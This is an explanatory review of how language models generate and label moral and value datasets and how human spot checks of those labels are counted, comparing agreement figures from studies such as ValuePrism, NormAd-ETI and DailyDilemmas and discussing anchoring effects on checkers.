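# Human validation of machine-generated labels in moral and value datasets

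## How machine-labelled moral datasets are built and checked

A moral dataset is a collection of short texts about conduct, each with a label such as "this act is wrong" or "this choice expresses honesty". Researchers use these datasets to study moral judgment and, increasingly, to test and train language models, the programs behind chatbots. People once supplied most of the labels, but language models now often supply them, and often write the texts too, because they can process thousands of items quickly and cheaply.

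A *synthetic label* is a label (a moral verdict, a value tag, a rating) assigned by a language model rather than a person. Models make mistakes, so builders usually recruit *checkers*, people who judge the synthetic labels or assign labels of their own. Checkers are slow and cost money, and in many projects they see only some of the items. This is called a *spot check*. The builders report how often the checkers agreed, may drop some items, and publish the dataset. Anyone who then scores a model on the dataset treats the labels as *ground truth*, counting an answer as correct when it matches the label.

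### From seed to release

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, built NormAd-ETI, a test of everyday etiquette, with a procedure that includes all the usual steps. Their seeds, the source material that determines what a dataset covers, came from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that describes customs country by country. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) instead used everyday actions from an older collection of social norms, and *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used 158 value concepts that people had written out with practical descriptions.

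For each country and topic (such as dining or visiting), Rao and colleagues then gave the model GPT-4-turbo a set of norms and a target label, and it wrote nine short stories. In three, a character follows a norm ("Yes"), and in another three, a character breaks one ("No"). In the remaining three ("Neutral"), the norm comes from a different cultural region and has no bearing on what happens.

Labelling can be a separate step from generating text, but in some datasets the label comes first and a model writes a story to fit it. An error is then a story that doesn't fit its label, whereas an error in labelling text that already exists is a misreading. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) started from 70,649 existing Russian texts and had a model name the value that each one expresses. Its ten values (security, achievement, benevolence and so on) come from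 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite.

Automatic filters then apply a *filtering rule*, a stated condition that determines whether an item stays in the dataset. Rao and colleagues ran three rounds in which GPT-4 tested whether each story fitted its rule, and regenerated the stories that failed. Two further checks removed 73 items and then 20, which left 2,633. Chetvergov and colleagues kept a text only if a second model named the same value as the first. Of the 43,165 texts that both models labelled, 14,516 passed, and the researchers then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value, 1,000 in all. Chiu and colleagues cut over 50,000 generated dilemmas to 1,360 by dropping rare values and sampling 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics, which balanced the collection but did not test whether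 the labels were right.

People then check the machine's output. To limit costs, Rao and colleagues sampled 300 of their 2,633 stories and had three workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, review each one. The workers approved 84.2% of the time, averaged over five questions about each story, but only one of those questions was about the label itself.

The share of a dataset that people review varies widely. In *NormViz*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) sent all 8,456 candidate image pairs to people from the countries concerned and kept 3,272. Hao and colleagues had people discard bad scenarios before a model wrote the answer options, then review the options. Chiu and colleagues compared 90 generated dilemmas with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe their own conflicts, to see whether the two were alike. They checked the value tags only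 by matching words against the comments on five posts, where about 60% of the values appeared. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had three models vote on the value tags of their 1,501 scenarios and cited earlier studies as evidence that model tagging is reliable. Their own human studies tested the automatic raters that later score chatbot replies.

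Release is the last step in building a dataset, but the labels can still change afterwards. Yerukola and colleagues used NormAd-ETI as one of three sources of norms for their image benchmark, partly because people had already validated it. NormAd-ETI's builders have since published a corrected version, and Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) report in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* that 219 of its 797 Neutral stories are new.

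### Kinds of label, and what would make one correct

Suppose a nurse tells a dying man that his estranged son is on the way, knowing that he isn't. A model could label this act in several ways. It could give a verdict ("wrong"), as in NormAd-ETI, or name a value that the act expresses ("compassion"). It could also take a given value and state whether that value supports or opposes the act ("honesty opposes it"). The scenarios in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) work roughly like this, with a precept for each value and a judgment on whether an action satisfies or contradicts it. Finally, the model could rate the scenario as test material, judging whether it is realistic and whether it is a dilemma at all.

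Ratings of this last kind get less attention than verdicts, but they determine which items enter a dataset. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) turned their rules for writing dilemmas into 20 questions. GPT-4o, which had also written the dilemmas, used the questions to score more than 2,500 of them. The team kept 1,079, choosing for high scores and a balance of moral themes. An author graded 10% by hand and agreed with the model in over 92% of cases.

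What "correct" means for any of these labels depends on the standard one holds it to.

| Label on the nurse's lie | It fits a written definition if | It matches a group's view if | It is morally right if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict: "wrong" | the code in use forbids lying to patients | most people in the group call the lie wrong | the nurse ought not to have lied |
| Value tag: "compassion" | the lie meets the theory's definition of compassion | most of them name compassion | compassion ought to carry weight here |
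| Support or oppose: "honesty opposes it" | the precept of honesty, as written, rules it out | most of them think honesty counts against it | honesty really does count against this lie |
| Scenario quality: "both choices are defensible" | the scenario meets the builders' criteria | most of them find both choices defensible | both choices really are defensible |

(For a value tag the last column is a stretch, since calling an act compassionate does not commit anyone to approving of it. For the quality rating it is less of one. "Both choices are defensible" sounds like a remark about test design, and it is a moral claim.)

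Labels are easiest to check against a written definition. *TenetBench* (2026) ties its labels to clauses in professional codes of ethics, so a checker can compare each case with the relevant clause. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model rate 229 acts from −2 to +2. Their rubric reserves +2 for exceptional, often self-sacrificial virtue and uses −1 for ordinary wrongdoing. A petty offence stays at −1 even if it is the worst act in its batch. Two people with quite different moral views could both apply that rubric, and one could show that the other had misapplied it.

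Checking whether a label matches a group's view requires annotators from that group. Yerukola and colleagues recruited annotators from each of their 16 countries because they wanted to know how people there interpret a gesture or a gift. The NormAd-ETI stories covered 75 countries, but the workers who endorsed them came from the United States, Mexico and India. Those workers could adequately judge whether a story fits a rule shown on the screen, but their answers would be poor evidence of what people in Egypt think of leaving food on the plate.

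These two standards can give opposite answers about a single label. In one NormAd-ETI story, Alex is eating lunch at a friend's house when another friend turns up unexpectedly, and Alex offers the newcomer some of the meal. The label is Neutral, which is correct by the builders' definition because the rule paired with the story is about complimenting the food. Most people who read only the story would presumably say that Alex's offer was socially acceptable. Singh and colleagues found that models run into the same problem. The test asks whether the act is acceptable and offers "Neither" without explaining it, so one answer has to cover both whether the rule applies and whether the act follows it. Across seven models, average accuracy on Neutral items was 47% when the models were shown the rule and 5% when they were given only a country name. Low accuracy on these items largely reflects models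 answering a different question from the one the label is based on.

Surveys cannot directly measure what is morally right. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, reviewed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 never defined their moral terms. Several papers described their work as a study of what people believe, then built systems that make moral judgments about new cases. Vida and colleagues object that this runs into the is-ought problem, because facts about how things are do not by themselves establish how they ought to be.

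Suppose every checker says the nurse's lie was wrong. The builders have then learned how those people answered, but to conclude that the lie *was* wrong they need a further premise, for instance that these people judge such matters well. One can defend that premise, because ethics has to start from somebody's considered judgments and few would ask for a proof that gratuitous cruelty is wrong. But the defence is itself a moral argument, and recruiting another thousand checkers would not supply it. It is also weakest on contested dilemmas, which many builders seek out. A human check can therefore test whether a label fits a definition or matches a group's view, but it bears on moral rightness only with a premise that the check does not test. Some researchers say so explicitly. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) treats the majority label of three annotators as "a pragmatic comparison point,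 not as moral ground truth".

### Three checks that share a name

Papers use "human validation" to mean at least three procedures, and a reader who sees only that phrase and a percentage can't tell which one the paper used.

In the quickest kind of check, people see the model's label and accept or reject it. The result is an *endorsement rate*, the share of shown labels that checkers accept as correct or reasonable. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of the values that appear in real conversations with a language model, reports that the model's tags for the AI's values corresponded to human judgment 98.8% of the time, in a review of 80 conversations by six annotators. Showing the tags was reasonable because the model could write any value, and no person would have produced exactly the same list, so an exact comparison would have counted harmless differences in wording as errors. The annotators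 were told to list the values they saw themselves first, then check whether the model's list covered them. Still, they judged only whether the list was good enough, and several different lists could have passed.

In *blind relabelling*, checkers label the items without seeing the model's labels, and the builders then compare the two sets. They often use *percent agreement*, the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. Other statistics correct for chance agreement. Zhang and colleagues had three annotators relabel all 229 of their acts this way. The model's choice of moral category, such as care or loyalty, matched the annotators' majority on 198 acts (86.5%). Its rating matched their median on 207 acts (90.4%) and was off by more than one level on one act.

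Even with blind labelling, the reported agreement rate depends on how agreement is counted. Chetvergov and colleagues had two people label each of their 1,000 texts blind. At least one of the two agreed with the model's label on 95.0% of the texts, and both agreed with it on 61.1%. Of the individual human judgments, 78.1% matched the model's label.

The two people in that study agreed with each other on only 62.4% of the texts. When people differ this much, a model cannot match all of them, so the remaining procedure compares how often the model agrees with people to how often people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judged whether chatbot replies broke items on a rubric, and six annotators labelled 30 replies each, so that two people labelled every reply. The model agreed with the individual annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 88.9%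 of the time. These figures suggest that the model could serve as an additional annotator with little effect on overall agreement, but they do not measure whether the annotators were right.

Rao and colleagues' dataset shows how unclear the names for these checks can be. Besides the endorsement study, they had two graduate students choose labels for 480 stories with the relevant rule in view, and the students matched the machine's labels 95.6% of the time. In form this is blind relabelling, and one could cite it as evidence for the labels. Rao and colleagues instead report it as *human accuracy* against the ground truth, which treats the synthetic labels as correct and measures the students against them.

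### The example used from here on

Real datasets differ in many ways at once, so an invented example with simple numbers is easier to follow. Suppose a team builds a benchmark of 10,000 short scenarios, and a language model labels each one "acceptable" or "wrong". Human checkers look at 300 of the scenarios and agree with the model on 273, or 91%. Nobody checks the other 9,700. The team publishes the benchmark and reports that human validation showed 91% agreement, and other researchers begin to score models against all 10,000 labels.

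The numbers are plausible: *Value Kaleidoscope*, by Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, also reported 91%, on a larger sample of value tags and similar labels written by GPT-4. But the team's sentence leaves unclear whether the checkers approved labels they were shown or never saw them, and whether they had a written rule for "wrong". The following sections examine what this 91% establishes.

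## What dataset builders report: samples, checkers and agreement rates

Real teams report checks much like the invented one. They commonly have one to three people review each item in a sample of about a tenth of the dataset, and most of the percentages they report fall between 84% and 97%. The table below covers eleven cases from 2024 to 2026. These cases are not a random sample of the field, and teams that report a check at all are probably more careful than those that don't.

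In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Each post was labeled with one of Schwartz's ten values. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) had a model write 1,264 role-play scenes set in five countries. Each scene centers on local customs that one character has to learn. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had one model score each step of other models' moral reasoning. It divided 100 points among five ethical theories, such as Kantian duty and utilitarianism, according to how much the step relied on each.

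| Source | Year | What the model labelled or wrote | How much people checked | Who checked | What the figure counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorensen and colleagues | 2024 | Values, rights and duties that bear on an act; whether each supports or opposes it | All entries for 3,000 of 31,000 situations (10%) | Three Mechanical Turk workers per entry | Entries that all three accepted | 91% for quality, 87% for support or oppose |
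| Rao and colleagues | 2024 | Whether a character follows a social norm | 300 of 2,633 stories (11%) | Three Mechanical Turk workers per story | Approvals, averaged over five questions | 84.2% |
| Chiu and colleagues | 2024 | Dilemmas, and the values behind each choice | 90 of 1,360 dilemmas (7%) | The paper's own authors | Kappa between raters on whether a dilemma resembles a Reddit post | 0.53 |
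| Jotautaitė and colleagues | 2025 | The quality of dilemmas | 10% | One author | Grades that matched the model's | Over 92% |
| Nie and colleagues | 2025 | The main value in a post, and the verdict it favours | 290 posts (about 10%) | Two paid annotators | Mean score from 1 to 5 | 4.10 for the value, 4.38 for the verdict |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | The moral category and rating of an act | All 229 acts | Three annotators, blind | Matches with the majority category and the median rating | 86.5% and 90.4% |
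| Chetvergov and colleagues | 2026 | The value a text expresses | All 1,000 texts | Two people, blind | Single human judgments that matched the model's | 78.1% |
| Yerukola and colleagues | 2026 | Candidate image pairs about social norms | All 8,456 pairs | People from the countries concerned | Pairs kept | 3,272 (39%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | Role-play scenes | 100 of 1,264 scenes (8%) | People from the culture shown | Scenes rated acceptable; scenes rated free of stereotypes | 96%; 90% |
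| Huang and colleagues | 2026 | The share of five ethical theories in a step of reasoning | About 50 of some 14,000 steps (under 1%) | Three trained annotators | Cosine similarity between two sets of scores | 0.859 |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | 2026 | The values at stake in a scenario | None of 1,501 scenarios | Nobody; three models voted | Nothing | None |

The last row represents the practice of skipping the check, which is hard to count because teams that skip it have no figure to report. Checking a tenth of the data meant about 21,000 entries for Sorensen and colleagues but 290 posts for Nie and colleagues.

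How often people disagree with the model depends mostly on their task. When they see the model's output and accept or reject it, they reject 3% to 16% of it. They disagree more when they label blind, and 22% of the individual judgments on the Russian texts differed from the model's. Zhang and colleagues got 10% to 14% with blind annotators, but they compared the model with a majority or a median, which hides individual disagreement. The lowest rates come from clerical work. For *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which three guests advise listeners. The guests supplied the moral judgment, and models only transcribed the episodes, found each dilemma and wrote it out in full. The models found the right passage 97% of the time, and two annotators saw invented material in 1.3% of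 the dilemmas. Annotators can check for invented material against the transcript, but they have no comparable way to check whether "security" is the main value in a quarrel about money.

### Three workers and two yes-or-no questions

ValuePrism, the dataset that Sorensen and colleagues built for *Value Kaleidoscope*, has by far the largest check in the table. People had typed its 31,000 situations into a public demo of Delphi, an earlier model that gives moral verdicts. For each situation, GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that might bear on it, explained each in a sentence or so, and labelled each as supporting the act, opposing it, or able to go either way. For "Tipping to your landlord", for instance, it listed a duty of gratitude. This produced 218,000 entries.

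Three Mechanical Turk workers then checked each entry for 3,000 of the situations. They saw the situation, the entry and GPT-4's explanation, and answered two questions. The first was "This output is good (relevant, sensible, and reasonable). Yes or no?" The second asked whether GPT-4 had correctly labelled the entry as supporting or opposing the act. Workers could also tick a box and type in anything the model had missed.

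The instructions made it easier to answer yes than no. Workers who disagreed with an explanation had to consider whether someone else could find it reasonable. They judged the support-or-oppose label in light of GPT-4's explanation for it, so a fluent explanation could lead them to accept a dubious label. They were also told that finding no bad examples was fine and might just be luck. Much of this suits the purpose, since Sorensen and colleagues wanted a broad list of considerations that somebody might hold. But agreement that somebody might hold a consideration is weak evidence that it is what is really at stake.

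The workers earned, on average, at least $15 to $25 an hour, and the study cost $4,680, or about seven cents per judgment. Generating the entire dataset with GPT-4 cost $1,043.80. Checking a tenth of the entries cost more than four times as much as producing all of them, and a full check at the same price would have cost about $47,000. Prices for model output have fallen a great deal since then, but human wages have not, so dataset builders are probably under more pressure to check only small samples.

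Sorensen and colleagues write in their abstract that annotators deemed the values high-quality "91% of the time". That is the share of entries that all three workers called good, though most readers will take it to mean that a typical worker approved 91% of entries. All three accepted the support-or-oppose label in 87% of cases. Individual approval rates were higher, so the abstract understates the result. According to the appendix, 97% of individual ratings were "good" and 95% were "correct". These rates are what we would expect if the workers rated independently. If each of three workers accepts an entry with probability *q*, all three accept it with probability *q*³. Setting *q*³ to 0.91 gives a *q* of about 0.97, and 0.87 gives about 0.95.

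The close match also points to a weakness, because workers rarely objected to the same entries. With three workers rating each entry, 100 entries receive 300 ratings. About nine of those ratings (3%) were negative, and nine entries failed to win unanimous approval. That is about one objection per failed entry, so when one worker rejected an entry, the other two had nearly always accepted it. Almost no entries would have failed a majority vote. The workers' chance-corrected agreement was therefore close to zero (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.04 for quality and 0.12 for support or oppose). Sorensen and colleagues attribute this to the skew in the ratings, which is a known effect but only part of the explanation.

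The scattered objections could be slips, in which case more than 97% of the entries are sound, or they could be real faults that most workers missed. If 30% of the entries were faulty and each worker noticed only one fault in ten, individual approval would be 97% and unanimous approval 92%, almost exactly what the study found. That scenario is probably too pessimistic, but it can't be ruled out from the ratings alone. To rule it out, the researchers would have needed to mix in entries they knew to be bad and see whether workers caught them.

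Sorensen and colleagues also ran a second study, with 613 people in the United States whom they recruited to cover a wide mix of backgrounds. These people saw 683 entries for 100 situations, and this time the question was "Do you personally agree with this value claim, as related to the action?" They agreed 81% of the time. Agreement reached 100% for the claim that encouraging people to prevent theft promotes personal responsibility, and fell to 8% for the duty of gratitude to one's landlord. The share who felt that something was missing rose even more sharply. Workers in the first study had suggested a missing item 0.35% of the time, and in the second study, where everyone had to answer a direct question about it, 30% reported a missing perspective. (Many of those gave no usable detail, and some wrote only "Yes".)

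Both pairs of figures measure the same GPT-4 output. As Sorensen and colleagues point out, people can find an entry reasonable without sharing the view it expresses, so 97% and 81% are compatible. The gap on missing items is harder to explain this way. The 0.35% figure comes from an optional box at the end of a paid task, so it mostly reflects how many workers were willing to do extra typing and is weak evidence that the lists were complete.

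The second study also compared demographic groups and found no significant differences after correcting for its 32 tests. A few entries split people sharply. For example, 16 of 17 liberals and 7 of 17 conservatives accepted that someone sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851 has a duty to protect life. But few people from any one group saw each entry, and among 683 entries a gap that wide should turn up once or twice by chance, so the example doesn't establish a political divide.

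### Checks that bypass the labels

The agreement figure published in *DailyDilemmas* has little to do with the dataset's labels. To compare the dilemmas with Reddit posts, Chiu and colleagues took 30 posts from a forum that collects especially contested cases and used a text-similarity model to find the three closest dilemmas for each. Some of the authors then marked each of the 90 dilemmas as similar to its post or not. A dilemma counted as similar if it met any one of four criteria in the guidelines, such as telling the same story from the other side.

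In one post, a father of two small boys says his wife resents the Dungeons & Dragons game he plays every other Sunday. The closest generated dilemma is about a video-game enthusiast whose new partner feels neglected, and both raters called it similar. The next closest is about a single parent with two jobs and a troubled child, and only one rater called it similar.

About half of the dilemmas counted as similar. Chiu and colleagues report agreement between raters as an F1 score of 85.7% (a measure that balances false matches against missed ones) and a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. Both figures fit the same set of answers if the raters were compared on whether each of the 30 posts had at least one similar dilemma. In that case, both raters said yes for 18 posts, both said no for six, and they disagreed on the other six, which gives a raw agreement of 80%.

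The comparison also starts only from real posts and looks for counterparts in the dataset, so it tests how well the dataset covers real life. A dataset could have a good counterpart for every Reddit post and still contain a thousand contrived dilemmas, because raters did not have to look at dilemmas that resembled no post.

*DailyDilemmas* assigns each value tag to a person and to one of two choices. When a dinner guest dislikes the food a friend has cooked, eating it is tagged with the friend's "care" and declining it with the guest's "honesty". When a model picks a choice, the researchers count that choice's tags as values the model selected, so all the conclusions about which models favour or neglect truthfulness depend on the tags. Chiu and colleagues tested the tags only by word matching on five posts, which they chose because the dilemmas fitted those posts well. A comment containing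 "honest" would count towards the tag "honesty" whatever the commenter was saying about it. Word matching also can't show whether a tag is on the right choice, which the results depend on. The kappa of 0.53 does not measure the reliability of the value tags.

The check in *From Stability to Inconsistency* comes closer to testing the labels, because one author graded dilemmas on the same rules as GPT-4o: realism, whether the options are equally compelling, and how well each option represents its moral foundation. Jotautaitė and colleagues do not say whether their 92% agreement counts whole dilemmas or single grades. A tenth of the final set would be 108 dilemmas, or about 2,000 grades. They also do not report a chance-corrected figure, which would matter if the author's sample came from the high-scoring dilemmas that the team kept. GPT-4o had rated nearly all of those highly, so a human grader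 who did the same would agree with it almost automatically.

A single overall percentage also hides differences between the foundations. Each dilemma is supposed to offer six courses of action, one each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. By the paper's count, care is represented in 1,068 of the 1,079 dilemmas, but loyalty in only 821, liberty in 806 and sanctity in 803. The main finding is that every model tends to choose care and fairness and rarely chooses sanctity or loyalty. Part of that pattern may well arise because the sanctity and loyalty options are weak or missing in about a quarter of the dilemmas. Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and also list GPT-4o's double role as writer and grader among the limitations. A second grader and a breakdown by foundation would have shown how much these limitations affect the main finding.

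Liu and colleagues also checked scenes. They sampled 20 from each of their five countries and asked people from the culture concerned whether each scene was acceptable and whether it relied on stereotypes. The raters found 96 of the 100 acceptable and 90 free of stereotyping. These overall figures are hard to interpret because the countries have different numbers of scenes. The 20 sampled scenes are 18% of the Chinese set but only 6% of the Japanese set, which is the largest. To their credit, Liu and colleagues reported that most of the ten flagged scenes involved the roles of Japanese women. If seven of the ten were Japanese, for example, then 35% of the Japanese sample had a problem, which the overall 90% would hide. They did not validate the customs behind the scenes, reasoning that people had supplied them originally.

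### Ratings on a scale

Nie and colleagues asked checkers to score labels, so that no one had to accept or reject outright a label that was only partly right. They had trained language models to rate a chosen value, such as security, as unimportant, and wanted to see whether the models' verdicts on real quarrels would shift to match. This required two labels for every Reddit post, the value at stake and the verdict that someone who cares a lot about that value would give. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses a friend a large loan. GPT-4o labeled the value "security" and predicted that people who prize security would side with the refusal and people who don't would side with the friend.

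Two paid annotators scored 290 of these posts, about 10% from each value. For the value tag, 5 meant the value was central to the conflict, 3 meant it could apply but another might be more central, and 1 meant it was unrelated or contradicted. The verdict label had a similar scale, on which 1 meant the direction was reversed or unsupported. Scores averaged 4.10 for the value tag and 4.38 for the verdict label.

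The two annotators gave identical scores to 58.3% of the value tags and 71.7% of the verdict labels, and came within one point of each other on 93.1% and 90.3%. Nie and colleagues also report a weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps between scores more than small ones, of 0.71 and 0.70. These figures measure how far the two annotators agreed about the quality of GPT-4o's labels, not how far people agreed with GPT-4o, so they could be high even if both annotators rated the labels as poor.

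Still, these two annotators tended to find the same labels weak, which is useful information that the ValuePrism ratings lacked.

Nie and colleagues fairly describe the average score of 4.10 as "generally reasonable", but the paper doesn't report how many labels scored low. That average could come from posts that nearly all scored 4, or from a dataset in which 77% of the tags were perfect and the rest were flatly wrong. The other statistics narrow this down. Weighted kappa compares the actual gaps between annotators' scores with the gaps expected if the scores were shuffled, so it can't reach 0.71 unless scores vary a good deal from post to post. The published figures imply that at least 8% of the scores for value tags were 3 or lower, meaning the annotator found the tag doubtful or worse. That minimum assumes these scores were all 1s. If they were 2s, the share would have to be about 16%.

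Pooling all ten values has another drawback. A one-in-ten sample includes 50 of the 500 posts tagged "self-direction", but only about ten of the 95 tagged "achievement" and perhaps one of the 13 tagged "stimulation". Separate scores would have helped most for conformity. When Nie and colleagues trained models to give less weight to conformity, the verdicts of all three models moved slightly in the wrong direction. Bad labels could cause that. Nie and colleagues blamed the wording of their training statements, and rewriting the statements turned the effect positive in all three models, which supports their explanation. Human scores for the conformity labels alone would have directly tested whether bad labels were the cause. They do call the labels a proxy and say that they do not treat them as unambiguous ground truth.

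Huang and colleagues had a harder comparison, since both the model and the annotators divided 100 points among five theories. They compared the two sets of points using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. The average was 0.859, but lists of positive numbers rarely score near 0. For example, if the model gave a step 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 points, an annotator who ignored the text and gave every theory 20 points would score 0.89 against it. That split would be ordinary, since the model's top score for a step is most often around 35. The average therefore can't by itself distinguish careful agreement from annotators ignoring the text. Huang and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate, which seems a fair upper estimate.

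They also asked annotators whether the switches from one theory to another within a chain of reasoning were logically justified, and the answer was yes in 94.4% of 90 judgments. This seems inconsistent with their automated measure of justified switching, which averages about 0.19 out of 1 and which they take to suggest that most switches lack explicit justification. Either the annotators were lenient or the automated rater was severe, and the high approval rate does not show which.

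### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The percentages 98.8%, 92%, 91%, 84% and 78% count different things, so ranking them doesn't show which datasets are more trustworthy. The choice of what to count can by itself change a figure by more than the gaps between these percentages, as with the Russian texts.

Suppose three people checked each of the invented team's 300 scenarios. "91% agreement" could mean that all three accepted the label on 273 scenarios, or that 819 of the 900 individual answers were yes. If checkers decide independently, the same individual acceptance rate gives very different percentages under these two definitions.

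| Each checker accepts | All three accept | At least two of three accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 91% | 99.7% |
| 91% | 75% | 98% |
| 84% | 59% | 93% |

(Independence is the assumption that does the work here. If the checkers all object to the same items, the three columns come out equal, so the real figure for unanimity can lie anywhere from slightly below the second column up to the first.)

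Converting agreement rates to a single-checker basis can reverse their order. Jotautaitė and colleagues report 92% and Sorensen and colleagues report 91% for ValuePrism, but the first is one person's agreement rate and the second is the rate at which three checkers all agreed. Per checker, the rates are 92% and 97%. Conversion also widens the gap between ValuePrism and Rao and colleagues' 84.2%, which is already an average over individual answers, from seven points to thirteen. The questions still differ, because Rao and colleagues' workers had the norm in front of them and could find a definite mismatch, while the ValuePrism workers had to say whether somebody could think the label was right.

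Agreement rates also depend on how closely two ratings on a scale must match. In the check by Nie and colleagues, the same scores give 58% exact agreement and 93% agreement within one point. Agreement within one point is a loose standard on a five-point scale. An annotator who always answered 4 would meet it for every score of 3, 4 or 5, which covers most scores for labels this good. The 93% is therefore not comparable to the 92% from Jotautaitė and colleagues, which counts exact matches.

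Agreement rates depend on the task as well as on how agreement is counted. Sorensen and colleagues also showed two workers the same pair of lists of values. The workers agreed on which list was more accurate only 46% of the time, and on which they preferred overall 57% of the time. They came from the same marketplace as the workers who approved 97% of single entries. People readily approve one plausible item but often disagree when they have to choose between two plausible sets.

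Figures are comparable when one team applies the same procedure to two models. Liu and colleagues tested Gemma4-31B and Qwen3-32B as judges of whether a character had respected local customs. They sampled 60 judgments from each model, had two people review them, and counted a judgment as wrong if either person objected. Both reviewers accepted 55 of Gemma's judgments (91.67%) and 44 of Qwen's (73.3%). This strict rule gives lower rates than a single reviewer would. If the reviewers objected independently and equally often, each would have accepted about 96% of Gemma's judgments and 86% of Qwen's. But the same rule applied to both models, and a difference of eleven judgments is too large to attribute to chance, so Liu and colleagues had good grounds for choosing Gemma.

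## What checkers are asked and shown, and who they are

Liu and colleagues could compare two models because they kept the checking procedure fixed. To see how the procedure affects the results, researchers have to keep the items and machine labels the same and change only what the checkers see. Dataset builders rarely do this with their own labels, but experiments on related tasks show that changing what checkers see can make a poor-looking set of labels look good.

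### The same labels, shown and hidden

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, preregistered their hypotheses and collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowd workers. The study did not use moral labels. Five workers tagged each of 200 quotes from small group discussions about vaccines and local support during the pandemic. New York City's health department and its partners had held the discussions in 2022, and community workers then drew up 20 tags for what people had said, such as "Family & Friends" as a reason to get vaccinated.

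A control group saw only the quote and the possible tags. Three other groups also saw the tags GPT-4 had chosen. One group saw them as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted in the form. The table gives the share of GPT-4's tags that the crowd also chose, depending on how many of the five workers had to choose a tag before it counted.

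| Workers who must choose the tag | GPT-4's tags hidden | GPT-4's tags shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's tags against the crowd's majority labels, as in a benchmark. The same tags had an F1 score of 0.47 against the labels of workers who had not seen them and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen them as text. The score for the open model Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way, also with no change to its tags.

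The average combines very different results for individual tags. GPT-4's score on "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships" rose from 0.28 to 0.82, while its score on "Discussion of post-pandemic future" stayed at 0.81 because the unaided workers had already agreed with it there. The suggestions also changed the apparent findings about New Yorkers. Unaided workers found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's tags found 19.

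The suggestions may have helped, since a worker with 20 tags to keep in mind will miss some that fit, and a reminder corrects that. The published averages are compatible with this explanation. If GPT-4 and Llama each matched the true labels at about 0.79 and made unrelated mistakes, they should match each other at about 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.62, which is the score they got. Both groups of assisted workers may therefore have moved towards the same correct labels, or each group may have moved towards the model whose suggestions it saw. Comparing the two groups' labels directly would help to settle this.

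The highlighted form is some evidence that the tags didn't raise agreement only by helping checkers. It contained the same information as the line of text but produced the most unanimity (38% in the table), and a difference between the two can only come from how the form presented the tags. In any case, a builder who reports 0.79 has not measured what people say when nobody prompts them.

### Why a displayed label tends to win

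Psychologists call the influence of a first suggestion on later judgments *anchoring*. A checker who sees the label "compassion" next to the story of the nurse's lie starts from that label and looks for reasons to keep or drop it.

Moral and value labels also often have several defensible answers. A checker who hasn't seen the machine's label might tag the nurse's lie "kindness" but still accept "compassion" when shown it, so only a blind check would record a disagreement. The rate at which checkers accept the labels shown to them is the fairer figure for a dataset that only claims to list reasonable values. It is the wrong figure to quote if the dataset marks a model wrong unless it picks "compassion", because the model would lose points for an answer that checkers might have given themselves.

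Effort also affects whether checkers accept a label. Survey researchers have found that in dependent verification, where a second person checks an answer with the first person's answer in view, people tend to let the answer stand. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the role of effort in *Bias in the Loop*. They showed 2,784 crowd workers emissions tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked them to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had planted the errors. Some workers only had to click "incorrect" to reject a figure, while others also had to type in the right value. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures and let more wrong ones through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66%. The extra typing would have raised an endorsement rate even though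 the labels were the same.

The kind of error mattered much more than the typing. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of those that broke the written rules for what counts as an emission. Each percentage comes from very few tables, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. An incorrect moral label is probably closest to the last kind of error, because a label such as "wrong" doesn't look out of place until someone applies the definition. Beck and colleagues also tried offering a bonus for accuracy and opening with three wrong figures in a row to put workers on their guard, but neither made a clear difference.

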